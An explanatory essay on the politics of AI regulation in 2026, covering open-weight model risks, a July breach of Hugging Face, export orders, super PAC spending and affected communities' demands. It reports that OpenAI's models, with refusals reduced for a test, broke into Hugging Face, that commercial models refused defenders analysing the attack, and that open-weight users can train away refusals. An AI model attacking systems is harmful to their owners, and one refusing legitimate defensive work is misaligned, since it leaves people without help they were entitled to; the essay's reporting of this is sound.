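The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anyone who runs open weights on their own computers can leave out the filters. They can also train the model further on examples of obedient answers until it stops refusing, which takes far less computing than the original training. The developer cannot limit how often they use the model, close a suspicious account or fix their copy. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an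 analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that releasing weights removes essentially every technical control.

The harm this can do depends on the model's abilities. British and American government evaluators tested K3 and found it significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, Axios reported. Defenders also get some warning as long as open models trail closed ones. For example, if closed models reach a dangerous level of hacking skill in January and open models reach it in April, software companies have three months to use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

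Amodei's best argument is about biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Three months would be far too short to prepare for a new virus. The letter's claim that open models help defenders is about cybersecurity and does not address this risk. Amodei does not claim that today's open models have this ability, but he wants developers to test for it before release.

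The case for open weights is strongest where people need to study or control a model themselves. A scientist with the weights can examine the model's internal workings, retrain it and repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas the developer of a closed model may change or retire it at any time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). The law firm Mishcon de Reya uses open models for documents that must not leave its own computers and for work that a regulator or court may later need to check.

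The signatories' comparison with open-source software is less convincing. Programmers can read source code, find a mistake and publish a fix for everyone to install, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion parameters that way, and the owner of a modified copy can ignore any fix. Outside researchers may still discover safeguards by studying open weights, and closed developers can use those discoveries too.

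### The lesson of the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help analyse the attack. The closed commercial models refused because the material looked dangerous, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that the staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions.

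The attacking models' weights were closed, but this did not prevent the breach. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for a test. The safeguards on commercial models hindered the victim, which is good evidence that refusals designed for ordinary customers can hinder defenders in an emergency.

It is weaker evidence that developers should publish the weights of every capable model. The developer of a closed model could verify security staff in advance and give them a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Project Glasswing already gives vetted organisations early access to its cybersecurity models, and Mishcon de Reya favours this kind of tiered access. But a victim needs approval before an attack starts, and a small company may never get it. Anyone can use an open model without approval, which also makes it useful to attackers.

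### How a rule could restrict open weights without banning them

A government would struggle to keep Americans from copying a file that is already on the internet. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. But most users need a cloud company to run K3 for them, because at one byte per parameter its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, more than twenty times the memory of a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes. A rule that scared off cloud companies would therefore remove the model from most of the American market.

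**Distillation rules.** Kratsios distinguishes legitimate distillation, which produces smaller and more efficient models, from covert copying on an industrial scale. The letter draws a similar line, and Amodei agrees with its request for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Copying is hard to prove, since two models may give similar answers because both learned from the same public text, which now includes a great deal of AI output. If a law made developers prove that their training data contained nothing improperly copied, many small teams could not do so even if they were innocent. Advocates of open models warn in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that rules against distillation could also restrict independently developed models.

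Existing law only partly protects developers against distillation. Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is usually the best claim, since a customer who distils a model may violate its terms of service. But those terms do not bind someone who never agreed to them. The firm also finds the complaint awkward coming from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. Developers can use technical protections without limiting what anyone else may publish. In October Anthropic restricted customers' ability to alter a conversation's history, which Zhou describes as a way to make its models' reasoning harder to extract.

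Liability could lead hosts to drop open-weight models even if no law bans them. The order that the White House considered in 2025 would have required American hosts to guarantee the security of Chinese models and pay for any breach. If a host earned $1 million a year from a model and estimated a 1% annual chance of a $200 million claim, its expected loss would be $2 million a year, so it would drop the model. The developer of a closed model can reduce its risk by monitoring users, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, and it may have earned nothing from the user who caused the harm. Courts have not yet decided whether releasing a model that later enables a major attack counts as negligence.

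**Rules that assume a model can be withdrawn.** A safety law might require developers to shut down a model if it proves dangerous after release, or to update its safeguards. No open-weight developer could meet these requirements, so even a neutrally worded law would amount to a ban on open weights. Repeated testing raises a similar problem. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing models before and after release and allowing only those that pass on the market. If an open model failed a later test, regulators could make cloud companies remove it, but private copies would remain. The version of a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic endorsed would require independent tests every six months, while OpenAI backed a version without them.

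Governments can also discourage use through purchasing rules and publicity. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in November officials discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash to disclose their use of Chinese AI. DoorDash had signed the letter. The models would stay legal, but a company might stop using one to avoid bad publicity or keep a government contract.

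### The same test for open and closed models

Anthropic wants governments to require that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei says he wants the test results to settle whether open models are riskier, but the same requirement would affect open and closed models differently.

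| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Version that users can get | The model with its filters and monitoring | The model with any safeguards they choose to remove |
| If it fails the test | The developer adds safeguards and tries again | The developer removes the dangerous ability from the weights or does not publish them |
| If a danger appears later | The developer repairs or withdraws it | Hosts can remove it, but private copies remain |

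An open model would therefore fail more often than an equally capable closed one. This is fair if the test measures the danger each would pose once released, but not if it assumes that a closed model always keeps its safeguards. Thieves can steal weights, and developers sometimes switch off protections, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach. Evaluators should also test closed models without their filters and require better security from a company whose unprotected model is dangerous. Amodei does not specify this in his statement.

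Well-funded companies can most easily afford the tests. Mishcon de Reya thinks exempting less capable models is the right way to address this problem, but does not want AI companies to set the threshold alone. A low threshold would catch small developers who modify an existing model, while a high one might miss a dangerous specialist system. Anthropic and AE Studio have published research on modular training, which may make open models safer. If it works, an open-weight developer could pass the tests and still release its model's weights.

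All three of Anthropic's proposals would help its business. Chip controls would slow Chinese competitors, action against distillation would protect Fable, and Anthropic could easily pay for the tests. Amodei admits that a ban on American companies' use of open-weight models would also protect Anthropic from competition, but he rejects such a ban. This counts only slightly in his favour, because the narrower measures might give the company much of the same protection.

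Amodei's denial is consistent with reports that Anthropic lobbied for restrictions on Chinese rivals, since restrictions need not be bans. One anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies had proposed banning open-source models. The source did not name the laboratories, so the claim does not show whether Anthropic was involved. Amodei was already worried years before K3 that releasing a model is irreversible, though Anthropic has sold only closed models throughout that time.

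### The White House case against pauses and global controls

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), he said America was leading China "by a lot" and intended to keep its lead. He refused to "stifle growth" of something he said would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He had earlier called fears about AI a "hoax".

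The argument about China is strongest against a pause that binds only American companies, which is partly why Marcus opposes Sanders's bill and why the AI companies ask for coordination. It is much weaker against an agreement that would also bind China. The White House needs another reason to reject such an agreement, such as a belief that China would cheat or that the harm from slower growth would outweigh the benefits. Cheating is a serious concern because inspection would be difficult, but the United States has to negotiate to find out what China would accept. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, so China's government does not want unlimited release either.

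The accusations against Moonshot are another reason officials cannot simply assume that faster American development keeps China far behind. If Chinese companies owe their recent progress to copying American models, a slowdown in America would slow them too, as the AI Futures Project argues. If they can reach the frontier without copying, America's lead is less secure than Trump suggested.

Kratsios and his colleagues have tried to protect open development while punishing Chinese copying. In August, officials finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models that covers only closed ones. It states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. Many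 of the best open models are Chinese, so the exemption helps China, even though the White House gives Chinese competition as its reason to avoid stricter rules.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June, three months before Trump's speech, his government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and the three-day-old Fable 5. Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared online service, so it switched both models off worldwide. The Next Web calls the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than chips.

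Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability in question. About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order because it had taken the best tools away from defenders. Six weeks later, the signatories of the open-weights letter made much the same argument. Anthropic could accept that argument in June and reject it in July without contradicting itself, because it wanted to sell access to a model that it could still monitor and withdraw, unlike an open-weight model. But Anthropic had itself experienced a government restriction based on disputed evidence of danger.

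The order had the effect that Trump warns regulation will have. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the day after Fable went offline and cited the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%. Anthropic restored Fable during the summer, and the government moved towards the voluntary review that Semafor traces to an executive order Trump signed in June.

The White House therefore opposes only some limits on AI. It opposes international controls and long pauses, which would bind the government as well as companies, but has been willing to restrict individual models at short notice. Such restrictions let officials respond quickly to a danger that no law anticipated. They also give companies a reason to stay in the government's "good graces", the phrase a source used to explain to Axios why developers would submit models voluntarily. The White House does not plan to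 publish its review framework, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether officials treat competing companies alike.

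## How do money and access carry these interests to lawmakers?

AI companies' founders, investors and employees spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise unlimited sums and advertise for or against candidates but may not give them money. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Neither of the two main super PAC networks asks for a ban on AI development. They disagree mainly over how strict safeguards should be and whether a federal law should override the states' AI laws.

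### Leading the Future and Public First

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a $100 million effort to elect AI-friendly politicians from both parties. Campaign finance filings with the Federal Election Commission show that nearly all its money came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz's management company on 11 February 2026, half of it attributed to each founder.

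The lead committee raised $75.1 million in all, about $25 million less than the launch figure. Brockman may account for the gap. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million. Lovely (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from employees in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.

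Public First started some months later to counter Leading the Future. Its parent organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) non-profit, so, like ControlAI, it does not have to name its donors. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026) gave it $20 million in February and announced another $20 million on 21 July, on condition that the group not use either gift to influence an election.

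That condition restricts the group less than it seems to. Suppose a non-profit has $20 million from ordinary donors and wants to spend $20 million each on public education and elections. If a company gives it $20 million for education only, the non-profit can spend all the ordinary donors' money on elections. Anthropic's gifts may therefore have helped Public First's candidates even if none of the money paid for advertisements.

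By the end of September, Public First Action had passed about $23 million to the network's Democratic and Republican super PACs, according to figures in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. This was four-fifths of what the two PACs had raised. If the group kept to Anthropic's terms, all of it came from donors other than Anthropic, most of whom the public cannot identify. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises this secrecy, even though the Future of Life Institute helps to fund Transformer's publisher.

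Most of the donors whose names are public work at Anthropic. The network's bipartisan committee took in $3.4 million between April and June, according to Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Dario Amodei gave $1 million of this, and five other Anthropic employees together gave almost $2.2 million. An engineer at Google DeepMind gave $250,000 and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000. Anthropic itself had supplied a quarter of what Public First Action had raised by June, though Citation Needed's *Public First* calls the company the network's chief funder.

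| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Light regulation under one national law | Stronger safeguards, including state laws |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, barred from election use |
| Raised | $80.8 million by its super PACs | More than $80 million by its non-profit, to June 2026 |
| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |

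### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future opposed him when he ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district. By 19 February it had spent $1.1 million on attacks, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The totals eventually reached $8.2 million against him and $15 million for him. Leading the Future's network spent almost nothing against any other candidate in the election cycle.

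Published totals for the race differ. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the two networks in October. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported a higher figure by including other groups that favour AI safety rules.

Leading the Future's advertisements often have little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the network's Republican arm promoted a Texas congressional candidate as a "MAGA warrior" in an advertisement whose closest reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China". In New York, the network attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration agency ICE. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the network's backers.

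A group that wants looser AI rules has reason to campaign on other issues. Rogelberg cites an NBC News poll from March in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In another survey, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance. An advertisement about AI regulation would therefore leave many voters uninterested and might persuade the rest to support Bores.

Micah Lasher won the primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Bores's supporters in the AI debate outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, so the figures do not show that the industry's money defeated him after he had regulated it. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. He also promised much the same AI rules as Bores, and told both companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", Rogelberg reports.

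Nobody can know for certain how the election would have gone without the advertisements. They may have helped Bores in some ways. He said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

The money may still have influenced other politicians. White says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly want to send a message to other candidates. If a state legislator drops a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign, the industry benefits, but no election result will show it. The effect of the spending is therefore hard to prove or rule out.

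### A cautious general election

Sledge found that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future could have afforded more. It still had $31.5 million at the end of June after sending $20 million to its two party affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

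Committees linked to the network spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. It was the network's largest expenditure on a competitive race. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, Stan reports. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

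AI super PACs usually support incumbents, most of whom would win anyway, so even a long list of winners would be weak evidence that the super PACs' money decided the races. The support may still get these groups a friendlier hearing from the winners, a form of access that voters cannot see.

### The campaign to override state laws

Leading the Future wants a single national framework that would replace state AI laws. The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China. A newer group, Innovation Council Action, has pledged about $100 million to the campaign for lighter regulation, and its reported donors include the cryptocurrency investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, according to The Next Web (2026).

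Complying with many different laws is costly, especially for a small company. But overriding state laws can also be a way to avoid regulation. If Congress cancels them without substituting rules of similar strength, the result is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported Public First Action's position that Congress should not freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards". A company can therefore support national rules in principle and still oppose this campaign, because the dispute is over what those rules would contain.

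Anthropic's backing of state AI bills may have provoked the campaign. The company tentatively supported an amended version of California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed other state bills. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted such laws.

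By early December 2026, the campaign had not won a federal override of state AI laws from Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them, and states went on legislating. A slow-moving Congress, which Rogelberg thinks favours Leading the Future, delays new federal rules but also leaves the state laws in force. Only Congress can give the network the override it wants.

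### Two versions of a Massachusetts bill

A company can easily say that it supports regulation, but once legislators have written a bill, the company has to accept or reject particular duties. In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts, weeks after Anthropic had endorsed a stricter version. The stricter version required independent tests every six months and public reports on the findings. It also let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply and impose civil penalties. OpenAI's preferred version had none of these provisions, Axios reported.

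The stricter version of the bill might have raised rivals' costs more than Anthropic's. But it would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits, and a legal duty is much harder to drop than the voluntary promise the company withdrew in February. Anthropic's endorsement is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a general call for regulation, though it would be stronger evidence if the bill had been certain to pass.

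OpenAI may have gained influence by choosing the other text. Legislators who want to pass something without a fight can point to a version that a leading company already accepts. The company can gain this influence without donating to anyone, and it can still truthfully say that it supports a safety law.

### Influence without donations

Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied these less visible kinds of influence in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), before either super PAC network existed. They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy and asked what would count as regulatory capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The table shows how many interviews raised each of the six most common channels.

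| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems officials take up and how they define them |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby officials and argue for particular rules |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund or steer the research that officials rely on |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what officials learn about their products |
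| Status | 7 | Officials defer to people and firms they admire |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage |

Agenda-setting can decide a question before anyone lobbies on it. If a committee holds a hearing on how to beat China, witnesses will talk about chip exports and research budgets, and few will be asked about call-centre jobs. Campaigners for a ban also set the agenda when they persuade lawmakers to discuss human extinction. ControlAI's success with British lawmakers suggests that doing so does not always require a large budget.

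Information management is harder for outsiders to copy because only the developer has the unreleased model and its test records. In July, Axios reported that Altman would meet lawmakers and the White House to discuss OpenAI's upcoming models. Such a briefing may be useful and proper, but a union or a parents' group has no comparable inside information to offer in exchange for a meeting.

The experts worried most that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. This is closer to what Leading the Future's critics fear than to the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to keep competitors out. However, the interviews record the opinions of seventeen experts who may share the same assumptions, and the fact that many of them mention a channel of influence doesn't show that it works.

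### Who brings evidence to regulators?

Written comments on proposed federal rules are one possible means of information control, and they leave a public record. Before an agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-funded participants gain an advantage through the volume of technical material they submit.

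In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for this pattern in responses to 40 federal requests for comment on AI. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664, mainly by removing those shorter than two pages. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited and tested it against more than 100 comments they had marked by hand. They then compared kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

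| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times as many |
| Government body | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times as many |
| Individual | 0.6 times as many |

Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, made 55% of all self-citations. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

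This is good evidence that companies are not overwhelming regulators with references, but it does not show that they lack influence, because the study did not measure whether regulators used any of the evidence. A developer can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and an agency may learn more from that than from twenty references. Tran and colleagues also point out that industry has large advantages in lobbying, news coverage and congressional testimony.

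The researchers describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who give policymakers a wider range of options. Their data do not establish this, because many sources can support the same conclusion and the researchers did not record which policies each commenter favoured.

The comments the study excluded matter more for the people AI affects. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of them, about three-fifths of everything collected. The study also excluded mass campaigns, including near-identical letters in which an animation artist and a small-business owner objected that AI companies had used their work without consent or payment. It was sensible to leave mass comments out of a study of citations, because earlier research had found that they have little measurable effect on final rules. That finding also suggests that people who take part mainly by signing letters have little influence on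 those rules.

Getting an agency's attention also doesn't guarantee a change to its rules. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention comments from well-resourced groups and then reject them.

### What the public records miss

Public records allow only a rough comparison of what each side can spend. The figures below cover different periods and purposes, so they show each organisation's size rather than its lobbying spending.

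| Organisation or group | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's super PACs | $80.8 million | Raised for the 2026 elections |
| Public First Action | More than $80 million | Raised by June 2026 for education, policy and elections |
| Future of Life Institute | $46.2 million | Spent in 2025, more than half of it on grants |
| MIRI | About $7.1 million | Expected spending in 2025 |
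| PauseAI US | $0.3 million | Revenue in 2024 |
| Affected communities | Unknown | No public record adds up their spending on AI |

Funding differs as strikingly among the groups campaigning for a ban as it does between campaigners and industry. The Future of Life Institute can compete with a super PAC network, while PauseAI US could not have paid for Public First's first round of advertisements for Bores. The resources of affected communities are the hardest to measure. A large union may have far more money than MIRI but spends most of it on matters other than AI, and a group of neighbours opposing a data centre may never file a federal report.

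FEC filings also leave out much of the industry's own money. Leading the Future has an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, that does not disclose its donors. Bot Mutiny, summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group believes this breaks disclosure rules. The filings also do not cover state elections, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future has funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds. The FEC has also questioned whether Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, reported some of its spending on time in the weeks before the New York primary.

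Federal law requires organisations that lobby Congress to report their total lobbying spending and the subjects they raised, but not how much they spent on each subject. If a chip maker lobbied on AI, export controls and taxes in the same quarter, its disclosure would list all three without showing how much it spent on any one of them.

Money also has less influence when voters decide a question directly. On the night Graham lost in South Carolina, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

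## What do affected communities ask for, and who speaks for them?

The ballot measures on data centres gave residents a direct say that few other people affected by AI have. Workers, parents, artists and people in countries without a frontier developer mostly rely on organisations to speak for them. Those organisations usually ask for rules on particular products and practices. Some have also endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence, and in September 2026 a group of civil society organisations called for a worldwide halt to frontier AI.

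### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Unions, parents' groups and religious bodies joined campaigners for a ban in endorsing the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The institute released it in March, after a meeting in New Orleans in January. One of its more than 30 principles repeats the conditional prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence. Another opposes any system designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown, and sets no end date. Most of the others would lead to targeted rules, such as labels on AI-generated content and legal liability for developers.

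The Future of Life Institute's list of endorsers includes the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Parents RISE! and the Congress of Christian Leaders, alongside ControlAI and PauseAI. Endorsers agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so a union's name on the list is weak evidence that its members want superintelligence banned. According to Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, said she supported the principles because they overlap with the union's own "common sense guardrails", which are rules about how schools use AI.

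Other endorsers have a deeper objection, which labels and liability would not satisfy. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant people and their families.

### Workers and unions

By early May 2026, 40 organisations had sent Congress a letter about AI at work, reproduced in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The institute, a think tank that studies policy for working people, led the letter with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. The signatories warned that employers' use of AI could jeopardise workers' rights and expose workers to discrimination, and they asked for guardrails in federal law. Their complaint is about employers, not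 the developers targeted by the bills to ban superintelligence.

Unions also want to negotiate directly with employers over AI. In testimony to the Minnesota House, labour representatives listed the priorities of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and put stronger labour rights and collective bargaining first. They said that unions have bargained over new technology for more than a century and that AI is no different. A contract might require an employer to give notice before installing an AI system, or to have a manager review any dismissal it recommends. People who know the job would help write the terms, and Congress would not have to foresee every use. But most American workers have no union, so bargaining would not protect them unless the law also made it easier to organise.

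A union can reasonably want both a ban on superintelligence and bargaining, because a ban would do little for a warehouse worker whose hours are set by software already in use, and bargaining cannot stop a developer from training a model that makes the worker's whole occupation unnecessary. The support is mutual, since the Future of Life Institute added its name to the workers' letter after Congress had received it.

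### Artists and performers

Artists object that AI companies have trained models on their work without permission or payment, and that the models can then compete with them for jobs. The first complaint appears in the form letters that artists sent to federal agencies. The remedies that follow from these objections are consent, payment and clear labelling, none of which requires a ban on development.

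SAG-AFTRA and the Professional Audiobook Narrators Association both endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but it does little about the first complaint. None of its principles would require a developer to ask or pay before training on published work. The declaration would give people power over their "personal data", including a right to delete it from training sets. That term might cover a recording of a narrator's voice, but probably not an illustrator's published drawings. Performers get more from the principles on labelling and deceptive identity, because listeners would at least know that a machine was reading to them.

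A ban on superintelligence would not help an illustrator whose drawings were used to train existing models, because those models would stay on sale. Artists who sign a general declaration lend it their reputation and may get little of what they most want in return.

### Parents and children

Parents' groups worry about chatbots that encourage emotional dependence or worsen a mental health crisis. The declaration compares chatbots to drugs and would require tests before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking. It also calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children.

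In July 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations and experts asked governments for ten measures to make AI safe for children. 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, coordinated their statement, and Amnesty International was among those that joined. Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026) describes four of the measures:

- companies must show that systems affecting children are safe before selling them;
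- companies face meaningful penalties when their products contribute to violations of children's rights;
- governments prohibit manipulative design, especially features that encourage dependency;
- companies stop exploiting children's images, voices, school records and behavioural data for profit.

The first measure would keep a product off the market until the company had proved it safe, whereas most consumer law allows a product to be sold unless someone shows that it is dangerous. If "systems affecting children" includes any assistant that teenagers use for homework, most consumer chatbots would need certification. But this is a rule about products, so a developer could still train more powerful models and sell them to businesses.

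The coalition says its proposals only carry out commitments that governments have already made, mainly under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. That argument is weakest in the United States, which has never ratified the convention and is home to most of the leading developers.

The coalition can also cite children's own views. The UN Human Rights Office, 5Rights and others consulted more than 1,100 children in 49 countries, and 68% named the spread of fake information by algorithms as their biggest concern. None of the four measures above deals with it directly. Leanda Barrington Leach, who runs 5Rights, said that the children "aren't asking us to block AI innovation" and want to change the incentives that produce unsafe systems. This is her summary of their views, and she does not say whether they were asked about a ban. The consultation averaged about 23 children per country,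 so it is better evidence of what worries children than of how common each opinion is.

### Neighbours of data centres

Local governments can stop a data centre because a developer usually needs their permission to build it, but an illustrator has no such power over a company that wants to train AI on her drawings. On 9 November 2026 the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its data-centre moratorium until the end of June 2027. Until then the city will not accept applications for the rezoning or building permits that a data centre would need (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

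Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported in June that local governments had adopted more than 300 temporary or permanent bans on data centres since 2023, the vast majority of them in 2026. By August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, but politicians in other states were hesitant to follow New York's statewide moratorium on the largest centres. Greenwood cites a count by Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, showing that voters had decided 47 local measures by 4 November and favoured tighter controls in 46.

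It is harder to say how much these decisions have stopped. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. Fortune (2026) reported that this roughly matched the disruption in all of 2025, and the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833. Yet Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up by formal bans at 2.3 gigawatts, equivalent to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts developers expect to bring online in 2027.

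Both counts can be right. Residents can wear down a developer through hearings and lawsuits without any formal ban, and many bans apply where nobody has proposed a data centre. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes state and local governments increasingly acting before a specific project is proposed. The larger figure also combines cancelled projects with delayed ones, which may still go ahead. Data Center Watch sells reports on political risk to the industry, so it has some reason to make the risk look large. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion in halted investment for the third quarter. This may not be a decline from $130 billion, because halted projects are a narrower category than blocked and delayed ones.

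The residents mostly object to the local effects of data centres, not to superintelligence. Greenwood lists electricity and water use, noise, emissions and the cost of new infrastructure. Memphis officials, who are drafting permanent rules, also point to the backup generators, substations and battery storage that a large centre may need. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune, made a complaint that could apply equally to a steel mill. When a utility expands its network for a developer, she said, the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility."

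A developer can satisfy these objections without changing anything about AI, by paying for the grid upgrades, using a cooling system that needs little water and building further from houses. Chang reports that communities use their pauses partly to negotiate benefits, so a moratorium often starts a negotiation. Some voters surely oppose AI as well, but a ballot does not record their reasons. Sanders's data centre bill combines local concerns with concerns about AI, because lifting its construction halt would depend on jobs and product safety as well as electricity bills.

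A town's veto also applies only within its boundaries. If Edmond refuses a data centre, the developer can try another county, and Edmond's residents will still encounter the resulting model at work and on their children's phones. AI companies would run short of computing power only if many places refused.

### People outside the countries that build frontier AI

Two statements published within four days show how much civil society organisations disagree about the remedy.

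On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts demanded an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian organisation that defends press freedom, signed with other members of IFEX, an international network for free expression, and published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories work on subjects from labour rights to racial and environmental justice. They name present harms (fraud, surveillance, weapons and the loss of entry-level jobs) as well as the possible threat to humanity's existence.

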